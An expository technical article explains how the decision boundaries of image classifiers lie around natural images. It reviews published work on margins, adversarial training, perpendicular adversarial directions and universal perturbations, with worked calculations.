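# How the decision boundaries of image classifiers lie around the data, and what adversarial training changes

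## What is a decision boundary, and what would it mean for it to be correlated near the data?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as "whale" or "turtle", from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are layered functions with many numerical parameters that training adjusts using example pictures. The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score, so altering a picture enough to cross the boundary changes its label.

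Researchers became interested in the shape of this boundary because of adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network labels them differently. The original and the altered picture lie on opposite sides of a boundary, so every adversarial example is evidence of where the boundary is. Since 2016, several research groups have reported that the boundary passes close to almost every ordinary image, and that the parts of it near different images resemble one another. "Correlated" refers to this resemblance, which can take more than one form.

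### Images as points, boundaries as surfaces

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A photograph from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, has 150,528 at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels. An image with d numbers is a point x in d-dimensional space, and any change to the image moves that point.

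For each label i, the network computes a score f_i(x), and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) defines the pairwise boundary between labels i and j as the set of points where F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0. Because this equation removes one degree of freedom, the boundary in a d-dimensional input space has d − 1 dimensions, like a curve in a plane or a surface in three-dimensional space. Some points on it do not affect the classifier's output, because a third label scores higher there than the two that tie. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts only ties for the highest score, which is the usual meaning of "decision boundary".

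The margin of an image is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. The minimal perturbation r(x) is the shortest change that carries x there, and its length is the margin. (Strictly, the label changes one hair's breadth further on.)

The vector r(x) is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where they meet, so it lies along the boundary's normal there. To see why, consider a sphere centred on x that grows until it first touches the boundary. The two surfaces have the same tangent plane at the point of contact, and the sphere's radius to that point, which is r(x), is perpendicular to that plane. It follows that r(x) is a multiple of the gradient of F at x + r(x), where the gradient is the list of rates at which F changes with each pixel. This argument requires the boundary to be smooth at that point, and it ignores the fact that a pixel cannot be darker than black or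 brighter than white. The length of r(x) gives the distance from x to the boundary, and its direction gives the boundary's orientation at the point where they meet.

### A linear example

The margin and the minimal perturbation are easy to calculate for a linear classifier. Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the difference between the two scores is F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10. The weights are w = (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and the boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. In general, the margin is |F(x)| divided by the length of w, and the minimal perturbation is −F(x) · w divided by the square of that length (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015, *DeepFool*).

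| Point x | F(x) | Margin | r(x) | Where it lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 25 | 5 | (−3, −4) | (2, 1) |
| (6, 3) | 20 | 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (3.6, −0.2) |
| (0, 0) | −10 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |

The margins differ, but every r(x) is a multiple of (3, 4). The multiple has the opposite sign for the third point because that point is on the other side of the line. A linear classifier with two labels has the same normal for every point, whatever its distance from the boundary.

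The lengths in the table are l2 norms, the ordinary straight-line length, found by squaring the entries, adding them and taking the square root. Much of the literature uses the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Under that norm, the smallest change that moves (5, 5) to the line lowers both pixels by the same amount, 25/7 or about 3.57. This change does not point along the normal, and its l2 length is about 5.05, slightly more than the l2 margin of 5. Only the l2 version of r(x) can be used to infer the boundary's orientation.

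In high dimensions, the l2 and l-infinity norms of the same change can differ greatly. A change of at most ε per pixel can have an l2 norm of up to ε√d, which is about 388ε for an ImageNet photograph. Distances in different papers also can't be compared directly if the papers use different pixel scales. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports an average l2 norm of about 50,000 and an average l-infinity norm of about 250 for ImageNet pictures, which fits pixel values that run up to 255. Other groups rescale pixels to lie between 0 and 1, which divides all distances by 255.

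### Where natural images lie

To say what it means for a boundary to be "near the data", we need some idea of where the data are. Natural images fill very little of pixel space. A point picked at random looks like static, and, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out, even the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image. The manifold hypothesis says that natural images lie on or near a curved surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. If the hypothesis is right, an image can move along the manifold and become another plausible picture, or move off it into a region where the classifier has seen no examples. The decision boundary need not be equally far away in both cases.

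The hypothesis is still unproven. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call it controversial and repeat two arguments for it: small transformations such as a change of contrast connect each image to many similar ones, and the distribution of images is highly concentrated. They also estimated the dimension of the sheet from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Their estimates were between 26 and 43 for ImageNet and between 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they used. To check the method, they ran it on artificial pictures from a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten.

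The exact figures deserve little weight. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) lists eight estimates of the intrinsic dimension of MNIST's handwritten digits, seven between about 8 and 15 and one of 85. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, also argues that common image datasets lie on several disconnected pieces of different dimensions, not on a single sheet. These disagreements don't change the qualitative point that images occupy a tiny and structured part of pixel space.

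### Adversarial training

A naturally trained network learns from unaltered images. Its training procedure looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's scores favour the wrong label over the right label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced this goal with a min-max problem:

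minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes that an imagined adversary may make to an image. In their experiments it contains every δ whose l-infinity norm is at most some number ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change to an image can cause, and the outer minimum chooses the parameters that keep this loss low. With ε = 0 the problem reduces to ordinary training. "Adversarially trained" therefore describes a family of networks, one for each choice of norm and ε.

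Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. The algorithm starts at a random point within the permitted range of x, takes a small step that raises the loss, returns to the nearest permitted point if it has left the range, and repeats. The training procedure then updates θ on the altered image. The researchers checked the approximation by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that the search works well, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could still exist.

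If a network gives the right label to every permitted alteration of an image, the decision boundary is at least ε from that image in the chosen norm. The adversarial training objective has no term for the boundary's orientation or curvature. Training may still change both, but we can only find out by measuring them.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that boundaries are "correlated near the data" can stand for any of three claims.

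- Proximity: the boundary is close to images. The relevant quantity is the length of r(x), one image at a time. A stronger version holds that the boundary is close along many mutually perpendicular directions from the same image. Those directions form a per-image subspace, and they may be quite different for the next image.
- Shared orientation: the normals at the boundary points nearest to different images point in similar directions, or at least fit within a shared subspace of few dimensions. The relevant quantity is the direction of r(x), compared across images.
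- Shared curvature: the boundary bends along the same directions around different images. The relevant quantities are the principal curvatures at x + r(x), which state how strongly the boundary bends along each of its own directions. They are positive where it bows in towards the image and negative where it bows away.

These claims are independent. For example, if images lie on a circle of radius 1 in a plane and the boundary is a circle of radius 1.1 with the same center, every margin is 0.1, but the normals point in all directions. Proximity therefore doesn't imply shared orientation. It doesn't imply shared curvature either, because the direction in which the boundary bends changes around the circle.

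The straight line in the worked example has the same normal everywhere, however far it is from the data. Linear classifiers with more labels are similar, since with L labels all the normals fit into L − 1 dimensions. Shared orientation can therefore result from the classifier being simple, and we can't infer from it whether the margins are small.

A decision boundary can have shared curvature, meaning that it curves along a common direction near many images, without having a common normal. The wall of an upright barrel is an example, with the images inside at the height of its widest ring. The normals at that ring point in every horizontal direction, but the wall curves vertically at each of these points. If the barrel is wide enough, images near its centre also have large margins.

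Margin and curvature are not completely independent. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) note in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that at the boundary point nearest to an image, the radius of any positive bend must exceed the margin. If the bend were tighter, another part of the boundary would be closer to the image. Sharp positive curvature at that point is therefore possible only when the margin is small.

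Research on universal perturbations, single fixed changes that alter the label of most images, has used two of these claims in turn. The 2016 paper on these perturbations attributed them to "geometric correlations" between parts of the boundary, meaning correlations between its normals. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proved one theorem for a locally flat boundary with correlated normals and another for a boundary with shared positive curvature. The second theorem places no condition on the normals. Both proofs set every margin to 1 for simplicity, so neither is evidence about whether real images are close to the boundary.

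### Measured margins are upper bounds

A linear classifier's margin can be calculated with a formula. For a deep network, the exact calculation is generally intractable, as Mickisch and colleagues point out, so researchers estimate the margin with attack algorithms, which search for a small change to the input that alters the label. A common choice, DeepFool, replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, uses the linear formula to step to the approximate boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes.

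If x + δ has a different label from x, the straight path between them must cross the boundary, so the margin is at most the length of δ. The algorithm may have missed a shorter change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their algorithm, DeepFool, is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, although they believe its results are good approximations.

A minimal perturbation ends on the decision boundary and is perpendicular to it there. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested DeepFool's perturbations on CIFAR-10 for both properties and found that they often overshot the boundary and were not perpendicular to it. The paper's own algorithm adds a correction that turns the perturbation towards the normal, which reduced the median l2 length from 0.15 to 0.10. The boundary was the same for both algorithms, so a third of DeepFool's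 estimate of the distance to it was an error introduced by the search.

The direction of a perturbation matters as much as its length, because a perturbation that is not perpendicular to the boundary gives the wrong orientation for it. It is safer to compute the gradient of F at the boundary point that the attack found, although this gives the normal at a nearby boundary point, which may not be the nearest one.

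Because measured distances are upper bounds, a short one is conclusive evidence that the boundary is close, since a better attack could only shorten it. A long one may mean either that the boundary is far away or that the attack searched badly. Claims that a training method has moved the boundary farther from the data therefore call for caution. According to Mickisch and colleagues, stronger attacks defeated most published defences soon after the defences were published.

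## How close does the boundary come to an image, and in how many directions?

A short margin shows that the boundary comes close to an image at one point, but not whether the boundary there is a broad wall or the tip of a narrow spike. Measuring the distance to the boundary in other directions can distinguish the two. Researchers have done this along random directions, within random subspaces, and along sets of perpendicular directions that they chose because the boundary is close along each one.

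### Random directions and random subspaces

Classifiers that fail on a tiny adversarial change usually tolerate much larger random noise. A flat boundary is enough to explain this. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the image x, and let n be its unit normal. A step of length t along a unit vector v brings the image closer to the boundary by t(v · n), where v · n is the cosine of the angle between v and n. The image therefore reaches the boundary when t = r/(v · n).

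In d dimensions, the squared cosines between v and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. A random v favours none of these directions, so its squared cosine with the normal averages 1/d, and the cosine itself is typically about 1/√d. The image has to travel about √d times the margin to reach the boundary. (If v points away from the boundary, the crossing lies the same distance along −v.)

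The factor √d is 28 for MNIST, about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 388 for ImageNet. A change of length √d · r, spread over d pixel values, alters each value by about r. If the margin r is 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, random noise that reaches the boundary must alter each value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 0.1, which is plainly visible. The minimal perturbation alters each value by about 0.002.

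In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved this law and extended it to semi-random noise, where an attack searches a random m-dimensional subspace for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. If the boundary is flat, the best direction in the subspace is the projection of the boundary's unit normal, which has length about √(m/d). The distance to the boundary within the subspace is therefore about √(d/m) times the margin, which equals the margin when m = d and gives the √d law when m = 1. An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times the minimal length, which may still be too faint to notice.

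For curved boundaries, the theorem proves the √(d/m) rule, up to constants, if the boundary bends gently enough. At every point of the boundary between two labels, the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it must have a radius of at least about 5d/m times the margin. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, that is roughly 500 margins. For a single random direction on ImageNet, it is more than 750,000 margins, so the proof covers single directions only if the boundary is extremely flat.

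That radius is hard to measure in a deep network, but the rule can be tested. Fawzi and colleagues tested it on LeNet, a small early network, with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, with ImageNet. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace and divided the distance to the boundary within it by the rule's prediction, √(d/m) times the measured margin. They repeated this with subspaces of different sizes, from a hundredth to a quarter of all dimensions. The average ratio, which would be 1 if the rule were exact, ranged from 1.00 to 1.10 and was largest for LeNet on CIFAR-10 in the smallest subspaces.

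In a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the crossing point is ten margins from the image and almost ten margins sideways from the boundary's nearest point. Even at that distance, the boundary is on average about where a flat one would be. If the nearest point were the tip of a narrow spike, a random subspace would nearly always miss the spike. Two things weaken this evidence that the boundary is roughly flat. Far from the image, the search may have met the boundary of a different label. The researchers also estimated both the margin and the distance to the crossing point with a method like DeepFool, which overestimates margins, so the close agreement with a flat boundary depends on the two estimates having similar errors.

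A hundredth of the dimensions is still about 1,500 on ImageNet, so the experiment did not test single random directions there. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) studies single random directions. It derives the √d scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights, and reports that its bounds accurately predict how much noise deep image classifiers withstand.

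The subspace can also be built from recognizable patterns. Fawzi and colleagues used copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes, which gave a subspace with about one dimension for every 228 in the image. A faint combination of these words changed a photograph's label to "pineapple" without visibly changing the photograph. Their theorem assumes a random subspace, so it does not strictly apply to this one.

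### When a small subspace contains a label-changing perturbation

In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) asked what a subspace V needs in order to contain a short label-changing perturbation. They wanted to explain why attackers who can only submit images to a network and see its output succeed after surprisingly few attempts. One such attack, SimBA, changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values of the roughly 150,000 in an ImageNet photograph, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. By the √(d/m) rule, a random subspace of that size would contain a label change at a distance of about 9.5 margins.

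The analysis covers a classifier with two labels and a single score f, which is positive at the image x and must fall to zero for the label to change. Let g be the length of the gradient of f at x, and let α be the share of the gradient that lies within V, so α = 1 if V contains the gradient and α = 0 if V is perpendicular to it. If f were linear, a step of length s within V, in the direction that lowers f fastest, would lower f by sαg. If f bends, the gradient changes along the step. Let L be the fastest rate at which it can change. Bending then reduces the drop in f by at most Ls²/2.

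As long as s is no more than αg/L, bending undoes at most half of the reduction. A perturbation of length at most ε therefore changes the label if two conditions hold:

- f(x)/g is at most αε/2
- f(x)/g is at most α²g/(2L)

f(x)/g is the linear estimate of the margin. The first condition requires the image to be close to the boundary relative to the permitted length and the alignment of V. The second requires that the score not bend too sharply over the distance travelled. For a linear classifier, a margin of at most αε is enough, so allowing for bending halves the largest margin permitted.

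The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But without any alignment, V may contain no label change. For example, suppose one label covers a ball and the image lies outside it. If V is perpendicular to the line from the image to the ball's centre, every step within V takes the image farther from the ball.

For a random subspace of k dimensions, α is about √(k/d), which gives the rule above. Dohmatob and colleagues give an example with Gaussian data and a linear boundary through the centre of the data. With d = 10,000, their formula gives k = 100 and ε = 10, while a typical data point has length 100. The margins are short enough that moving points by a tenth of their typical length, within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, changes the label of about 68% of them.

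### Isolated pockets or broad regions?

Early papers disagreed about how much of the space around an image is adversarial. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced adversarial examples for neural networks, proposed that these examples are isolated, according to Paiton and colleagues. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then argued that networks behave almost linearly and that adversarial examples fill contiguous regions along the direction in which the loss rises, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts. Tabacof and Valle sampled the neighbourhoods of adversarial images and concluded that these images occupy dense regions of pixel space. He, Li and Song reached a similar view in 2018.

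Misclassified points cannot be isolated. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if a wrong label has the highest score at one point, by any margin, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around that point. Researchers disagree about how large these regions are and in how many directions they extend.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried to count the directions. They fixed a length ε and looked for as many mutually perpendicular changes as possible, each no longer than ε, that alter the label. For a single flat boundary at distance r, there can be at most (ε/r)² such changes. This is because a change of length ε reaches the boundary only if its cosine with the normal is at least r/ε, and the squared cosines of perpendicular directions with the normal add up to at most 1.

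A set of k directions attains this maximum when they are arranged evenly around the normal, as the three edges at the corner of a cube surround its diagonal. Each direction then has a cosine of 1/√k with the normal and reaches the boundary at √k times the margin. Tramèr and colleagues arranged directions around the loss gradient in this way and tested which ones changed the label.

On a fully connected network trained on MNIST, with ε = 5, the paper found an average of 44.28 such directions per image, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. Random mixtures of an image's directions, scaled to length 5, also fooled the network 99% of the time. About 25 of the directions also fooled a second, deeper network. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, had 15.18 directions on average, and only 2.24 of them fooled another convolutional network.

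A flat boundary could produce the count of 44, since (ε/r)² = 44 when the margin r is about 0.75. It could also produce the success of the mixtures if the mixing weights are positive. The count is therefore little evidence of how complex the boundary is. It mostly reflects how short the margin is compared with the permitted length ε.

The number of directions found also depends on the search method. Tramèr and colleagues tried two methods that add one perpendicular direction at a time. One found an average of 1.00 direction per image, and the other, which stayed within the region where the network is exactly linear, found 2.58. A flat boundary explains why these numbers are so far below 44. Moving perpendicular to the normal brings an image no closer to a flat boundary, so a search that begins with the normal leaves no useful directions to add. In the balanced arrangement, every direction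 points partly along the normal.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, repeated the balanced search on ImageNet with a standard Inception v3 network and the l-infinity norm. They looked for up to 100 directions around each of 500 correctly labelled images and found over 50 for 30% of the photographs. They also corrected the vocabulary by pointing out that the adversarial perturbations around an image form something more like a cone than a subspace, since a subspace contains the zero change, which alters nothing. The cone widens as the permitted length grows.

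Paiton and colleagues object that the directions in the MNIST count were not perpendicular. The search chose perpendicular changes, but the researchers then clipped the altered pixels to the permitted range before showing the image to the network. For example, if an image has two pixels, (0, 0.5), and the perpendicular changes are (0.3, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3), clipping turns the second change into (0, 0.3) because the first pixel can't fall below 0. The angle between the two changes then shrinks from 90 to 45 degrees. Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images and found no pair of changes that was still perpendicular. They found the same fault in the work of He, Li and Song, who had measured the distance to the boundary along 784 random directions meant to cover MNIST's pixel space evenly.

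The objection is serious for the count, because the limit of (ε/r)² holds only for perpendicular directions. Any number of changes can cross a flat boundary if they all lean towards the normal. But the objection does not support the idea of isolated pockets, since the clipped changes still altered the label. Paiton and colleagues also did not test how much clipping matters on ImageNet. MNIST digits stand on a black background, where most pixels are already at their lower limit. Photographs have fewer such pixels, so clipping should distort the directions less.

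### A search for fifty perpendicular directions

To avoid clipping, Paiton and colleagues built the pixel limits into the search itself. Their method looks for the shortest label-changing perturbation, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, then for the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. At each step it solves the following problem:

minimise over δ: 1/L(x + δ) + c · ‖δ‖

subject to three constraints: x + δ has a wrong label, all its pixels stay between 0 and 1, and δ is perpendicular to every direction already found.

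Here L is the loss for the correct label, so the first term shrinks as the network becomes more confident in a wrong label. The second term keeps the perturbation short, and a binary search sets the weight c that balances the two. Ipopt, a general-purpose optimiser, handles the constraints. The search is greedy, taking the best direction it can find at each step and never revisiting an earlier choice. As with any attack, the lengths it returns are upper bounds.

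The main experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten for each label, all of which the networks classified correctly. It used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each trained both naturally and adversarially (a later section covers the adversarially trained networks). The researchers limited the search to 50 directions per image, and it found 50 for all 100 images.

The fifty crossings could still each belong to a separate pocket, so the researchers also searched between them. In subspaces of increasing size, built from the directions found for each image, they drew 100 random mixtures of those directions and used a binary search to locate the boundary along each.

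The table shows how often the naturally trained networks still classify an image correctly after it is moved a given distance along the first, second, fifth or tenth direction. The MNIST rows come from a companion experiment on 500 images.

| Images and step length | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50), 0.1 | 51.43% | 62.86% | 79.06% | 83.82% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50), 0.25 | 1.91% | 4.76% | 7.62% | 10.48% |
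| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50), 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, 2 | 1.77% | 18.34% | 83.54% | 93.55% |
| MNIST, 4 | 0% | 0% | 15.05% | 32.74% |

The experiment is less precise than the decimals suggest. The CIFAR-10 percentages are consistent with multiplying the ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered test images, 95.25%, by the share of the 100 images that keep their label. If so, 1.91% means that two images kept their label, and 10.48% means that eleven did.

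For CIFAR-10, the boundary lies within 0.25 of 98 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. It lies within 0.5 of every image along all of the first ten directions. These distances differed little between the two naturally trained architectures. Even along the fiftieth direction, the perturbations for the naturally trained network were not visually noticeable.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that there is a large subspace around each image in which the boundary is "only marginally farther away than at its closest point". They take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated, and against the related idea that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. They also report that the distance to the boundary grows less than proportionally with the number of dimensions, and that most of the growth occurs in the first few.

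### What a flat boundary would give

How surprising these results are depends on what the same procedure would find if the boundary did not bend. Suppose the ten scores are linear functions of the pixels, at least within the region that the search explores. Let c be the image's label and w_i the weights of label i. Adding δ to the image raises the score of another label j, relative to that of c, by (w_j − w_c) · δ. The nine vectors w_j − w_c are normal to the boundaries between c and the other labels, and they span a space U of at most nine dimensions. A change perpendicular to U leaves every score difference unchanged, however long it is.

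The first perturbation that an exact greedy search finds lies in U, because any part outside U would add length without helping to change the label. The next one also lies in U, because removing any part outside U would shorten it and keep it perpendicular to the first, which lies in U. The same argument applies to every later perturbation. U contains at most nine mutually perpendicular directions, so the search can find at most nine perturbations. The actual search found fifty for each image, so either the scores are nonlinear or the search was not exact.

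In practice, a search can find more than nine directions even when the boundaries are flat, although the extra ones will need long perturbations. Suppose the search misses the normal of a single flat boundary by ten degrees. The first direction reaches the boundary at 1.015 margins, close to the minimum of 1. But the normal still has a component perpendicular to that direction, so a second, perpendicular direction can reach the same boundary at 5.8 margins. Pixel limits have a similar effect, since they can force a perturbation to leave U in order to remain a valid image.

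A limit on their lengths holds for any search. Let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on be the lengths of the perpendicular perturbations, and r the margin. A perturbation of length ℓ that crosses one of the nine flat boundaries has a cosine of at least r/ℓ with that boundary's normal. For each normal, the squared cosines of all the perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. Summed over the nine boundaries, this gives

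(r/ℓ₁)² + (r/ℓ₂)² + … ≤ 9.

If the boundaries were flat, fifty perturbations of equal length would each have to be at least √(50/9), or about 2.4, margins long. They could be that short only if all nine boundaries were equally close, their normals were at right angles to one another, and the search missed every one of those normals. So if "only marginally farther away" describes all fifty directions, and the first perturbation is close to the true margin, the boundary must be curved. Paiton and colleagues also measured the curvature directly, which is a better test than counting directions.

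The first ten directions are less decisive. In the table, 54 images keep their label after a step of 0.1 along the first direction, and only eleven keep it after a step of 0.25 along the tenth, so at least 43 images have a first perturbation longer than 0.1 and a tenth no longer than 0.25. If the margin is 0.1, steps of length 0.25 can reach a single flat boundary along at most six perpendicular directions, since (0.25/0.1)² is 6.25. One flat boundary therefore cannot account for all ten directions, though nine could.

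Slow growth of the distance with dimension is even weaker evidence, because a flat boundary produces it too. In an m-dimensional subspace that contains the normal, a random direction has a cosine of about 1/√m with the normal, so it meets the boundary at about √m margins. This distance doubles from one margin to two over the first four dimensions, but rises only from six to seven between the 36th and the 49th. The description "sub-linear, with most of the growth early on" fits this curve as well as the measured one. A distance is informative only if it is clearly below √m margins, which is about seven at fifty dimensions.

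To check their sampling, Paiton and colleagues repeated it ten times in the fifty-dimensional subspace of a single CIFAR-10 image and found a mean distance of 0.0933, with very little variation between repetitions. Under the flat-boundary baseline, that image's margin would have to be around 0.013. More than half of the images have a first perturbation longer than 0.1, so the boundary more likely bends and the distance grows much more slowly than √m, although a single image is weak evidence for a general claim.

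### Directions that leave the pixel range

For distances to the boundary in directions between the found ones, Paiton and colleagues report only boundary points at which every pixel is within its permitted range. In the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, these points cover at least 40% of the sampled directions, so up to 60% may be missing in some subspaces. A longer step is more likely to push some pixel beyond black or white, so the missing distances are probably longer than the reported ones, which would make the reported average within the subspace too low.

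The rule is reasonable because a point with impossible pixel values is not an image, and no camera or attacker could produce it. But it means that the results describe the boundary only where it runs through valid images, and they do not show that the boundary is close in every direction within the subspace. If the boundary were flat, about half of the directions would never reach it because they point away from it.

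The omission is unlikely to account for the whole result. If there were one flat boundary in fifty dimensions, and the researchers kept only the 40% of directions along which it is closest, the average distance to it along those directions would still be about ten times the margin, because many of them run almost parallel to it. With nine equally distant boundaries at right angles to one another, a rough calculation gives three to four times the margin. If the measured average is close to the margin itself, the omission alone can't have produced it.

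The pixel limits matter much more on MNIST. Paiton and colleagues describe their MNIST results as largely consistent with those for CIFAR-10, but for over 95% of the images the search found fewer than 30 directions. In the six-dimensional subspaces of the naturally trained network, 90% of the sampled directions met the boundary only outside the pixel range. The researchers attribute the difficulty of finding directions to the digits, whose pixels are almost all black or white. As a result, they say, most of the adversarial images lie in a thin layer between the decision boundary and the limits of the pixel range.

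On MNIST, the distance to the boundary also grows quickly from one direction to the next. A step of length 2 changes nearly every label along the first direction and hardly any along the tenth, whereas on CIFAR-10 a step of 0.25 changes most labels along both. Five networks trained from different random starting points gave similar results, so the pattern is not due to an unlucky training run. The evidence for a large subspace of close directions thus comes from CIFAR-10 photographs and two related architectures, and does not extend to handwritten digits.

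## Do the boundaries around different images point the same way?

A boundary can pass close to every image but run in a different direction near each one. The minimal perturbation of an image is perpendicular to the boundary where it lands, so comparing these perturbations across many images shows whether the boundary's normals are aligned. A less direct test is to look for a single perturbation that changes the labels of most images. If the normals near different images were unrelated, this universal perturbation would have to be large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did both in the 2016 paper that introduced universal perturbations.

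### Building one perturbation for many images

Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. For each image x, if x + v already has a different label from x, the algorithm moves on to the next image. If not, it uses DeepFool to estimate the shortest extra change that moves x + v across the boundary, and adds this change to v. Whenever v exceeds a chosen size, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit. It makes several passes over the images and stops once v changes the label of a target share of them.

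If two images have margins of 1 and flat boundaries with normals (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first image contributes (1, 0) to v. This moves the second image parallel to its own boundary, so the second image contributes (0, 1). Then v = (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41. If both normals were (1, 0), the first step would be enough, and v would have a length of 1.

If k images have mutually perpendicular normals and equal margins r, a common perturbation must have length √k · r, because it needs a component of length r along each normal. The length of a universal perturbation therefore gives information about how closely the normals are related. The algorithm looks for any universal perturbation within the limit, not the shortest, so a better search might find a shorter one.

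### Fooling rates on six networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per label, and tested them on the 50,000 validation images. They limited the perturbation v to either an l2 norm of 2,000 or an l-infinity norm of 10, on pixel values up to 255. Both limits are about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image, and the altered photographs look almost unchanged.

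| Network | Fooling rate, l2 norm 2,000 | Fooling rate, l-infinity norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The networks are more vulnerable than these rates suggest. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports fooling rates between 93% and 98% on validation images for GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and the two larger VGG networks, under the same l-infinity limit. Before each update of v, the method slightly adjusts the network's parameters and the images to make the correct labels easier to predict, which makes the network harder for v to fool.

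On CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared the universal perturbation with other vectors of the same l2 norm. At a norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of the images, and random noise fooled it on 10%. Three other vectors also did much worse than the universal perturbation: the minimal perturbation of one randomly chosen image, the sum of the perturbations of all the images, and the average ImageNet picture.

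The boundaries near different images do not share a single direction. If most of their normals leaned towards one, the sum of the normals would point along it and fool many images, but it does not. Universal perturbations also aren't unique. By shuffling the images, the researchers obtained five different perturbations for GoogLeNet, and the cosine between any two of them was at most 0.1.

### The argument from size

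Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take the gap between 85% and 10% as a sign that the boundary's orientation near one image is related to its orientation near others. With √d at about 388 for ImageNet and a typical margin near 50 on CaffeNet, the √d law implies that random noise needs a length of roughly 20,000 to move a typical image across the boundary. They argue that the best universal perturbation would need about the same length if the normals were unrelated to one another and to the margins, but the one they found has a length of 2,000.

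This reasoning holds for new images but not for those that the algorithm used to build v, because v can contain a little of each of their normals. For 10,000 images with perpendicular normals and margins of 50, the shortest perturbation that works for all of them has a length of √10,000 × 50 = 5,000, a quarter of what random noise needs. For 500 such images, a length of about 1,100 would be enough. Such a perturbation would be overfitted to its images and would do no better than noise on others.

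The fooling rates on the 10,000 images used to build each perturbation differ from those on the validation images by at most 2.4 percentage points, which rules out memorisation. Results from smaller sets are stronger evidence. With only 500 images, fewer than one per label, the 2016 algorithm fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the same algorithm reached only 16% with 500 images, while their own method reached 88%. Their method fooled each of the five networks they tested on between 84% and 97% of the validation images, using 500 training images.

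So a relation exists, but the argument from size requires only a weak one. A vector of length 2,000 needs a cosine of only 0.025 with the normal, or an angle of 88.6 degrees, to cross a flat boundary at a distance of 50. A random vector typically has a cosine of 0.0026. The universal perturbation is thus about ten times as well aligned with a typical normal as a random vector would be, but still almost perpendicular to it.

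By the same calculation, random noise of length 2,000 typically moves an image only about 5 towards a given boundary. The 10% of images that this noise fools must have margins well below the typical 50, so margins vary a good deal between images.

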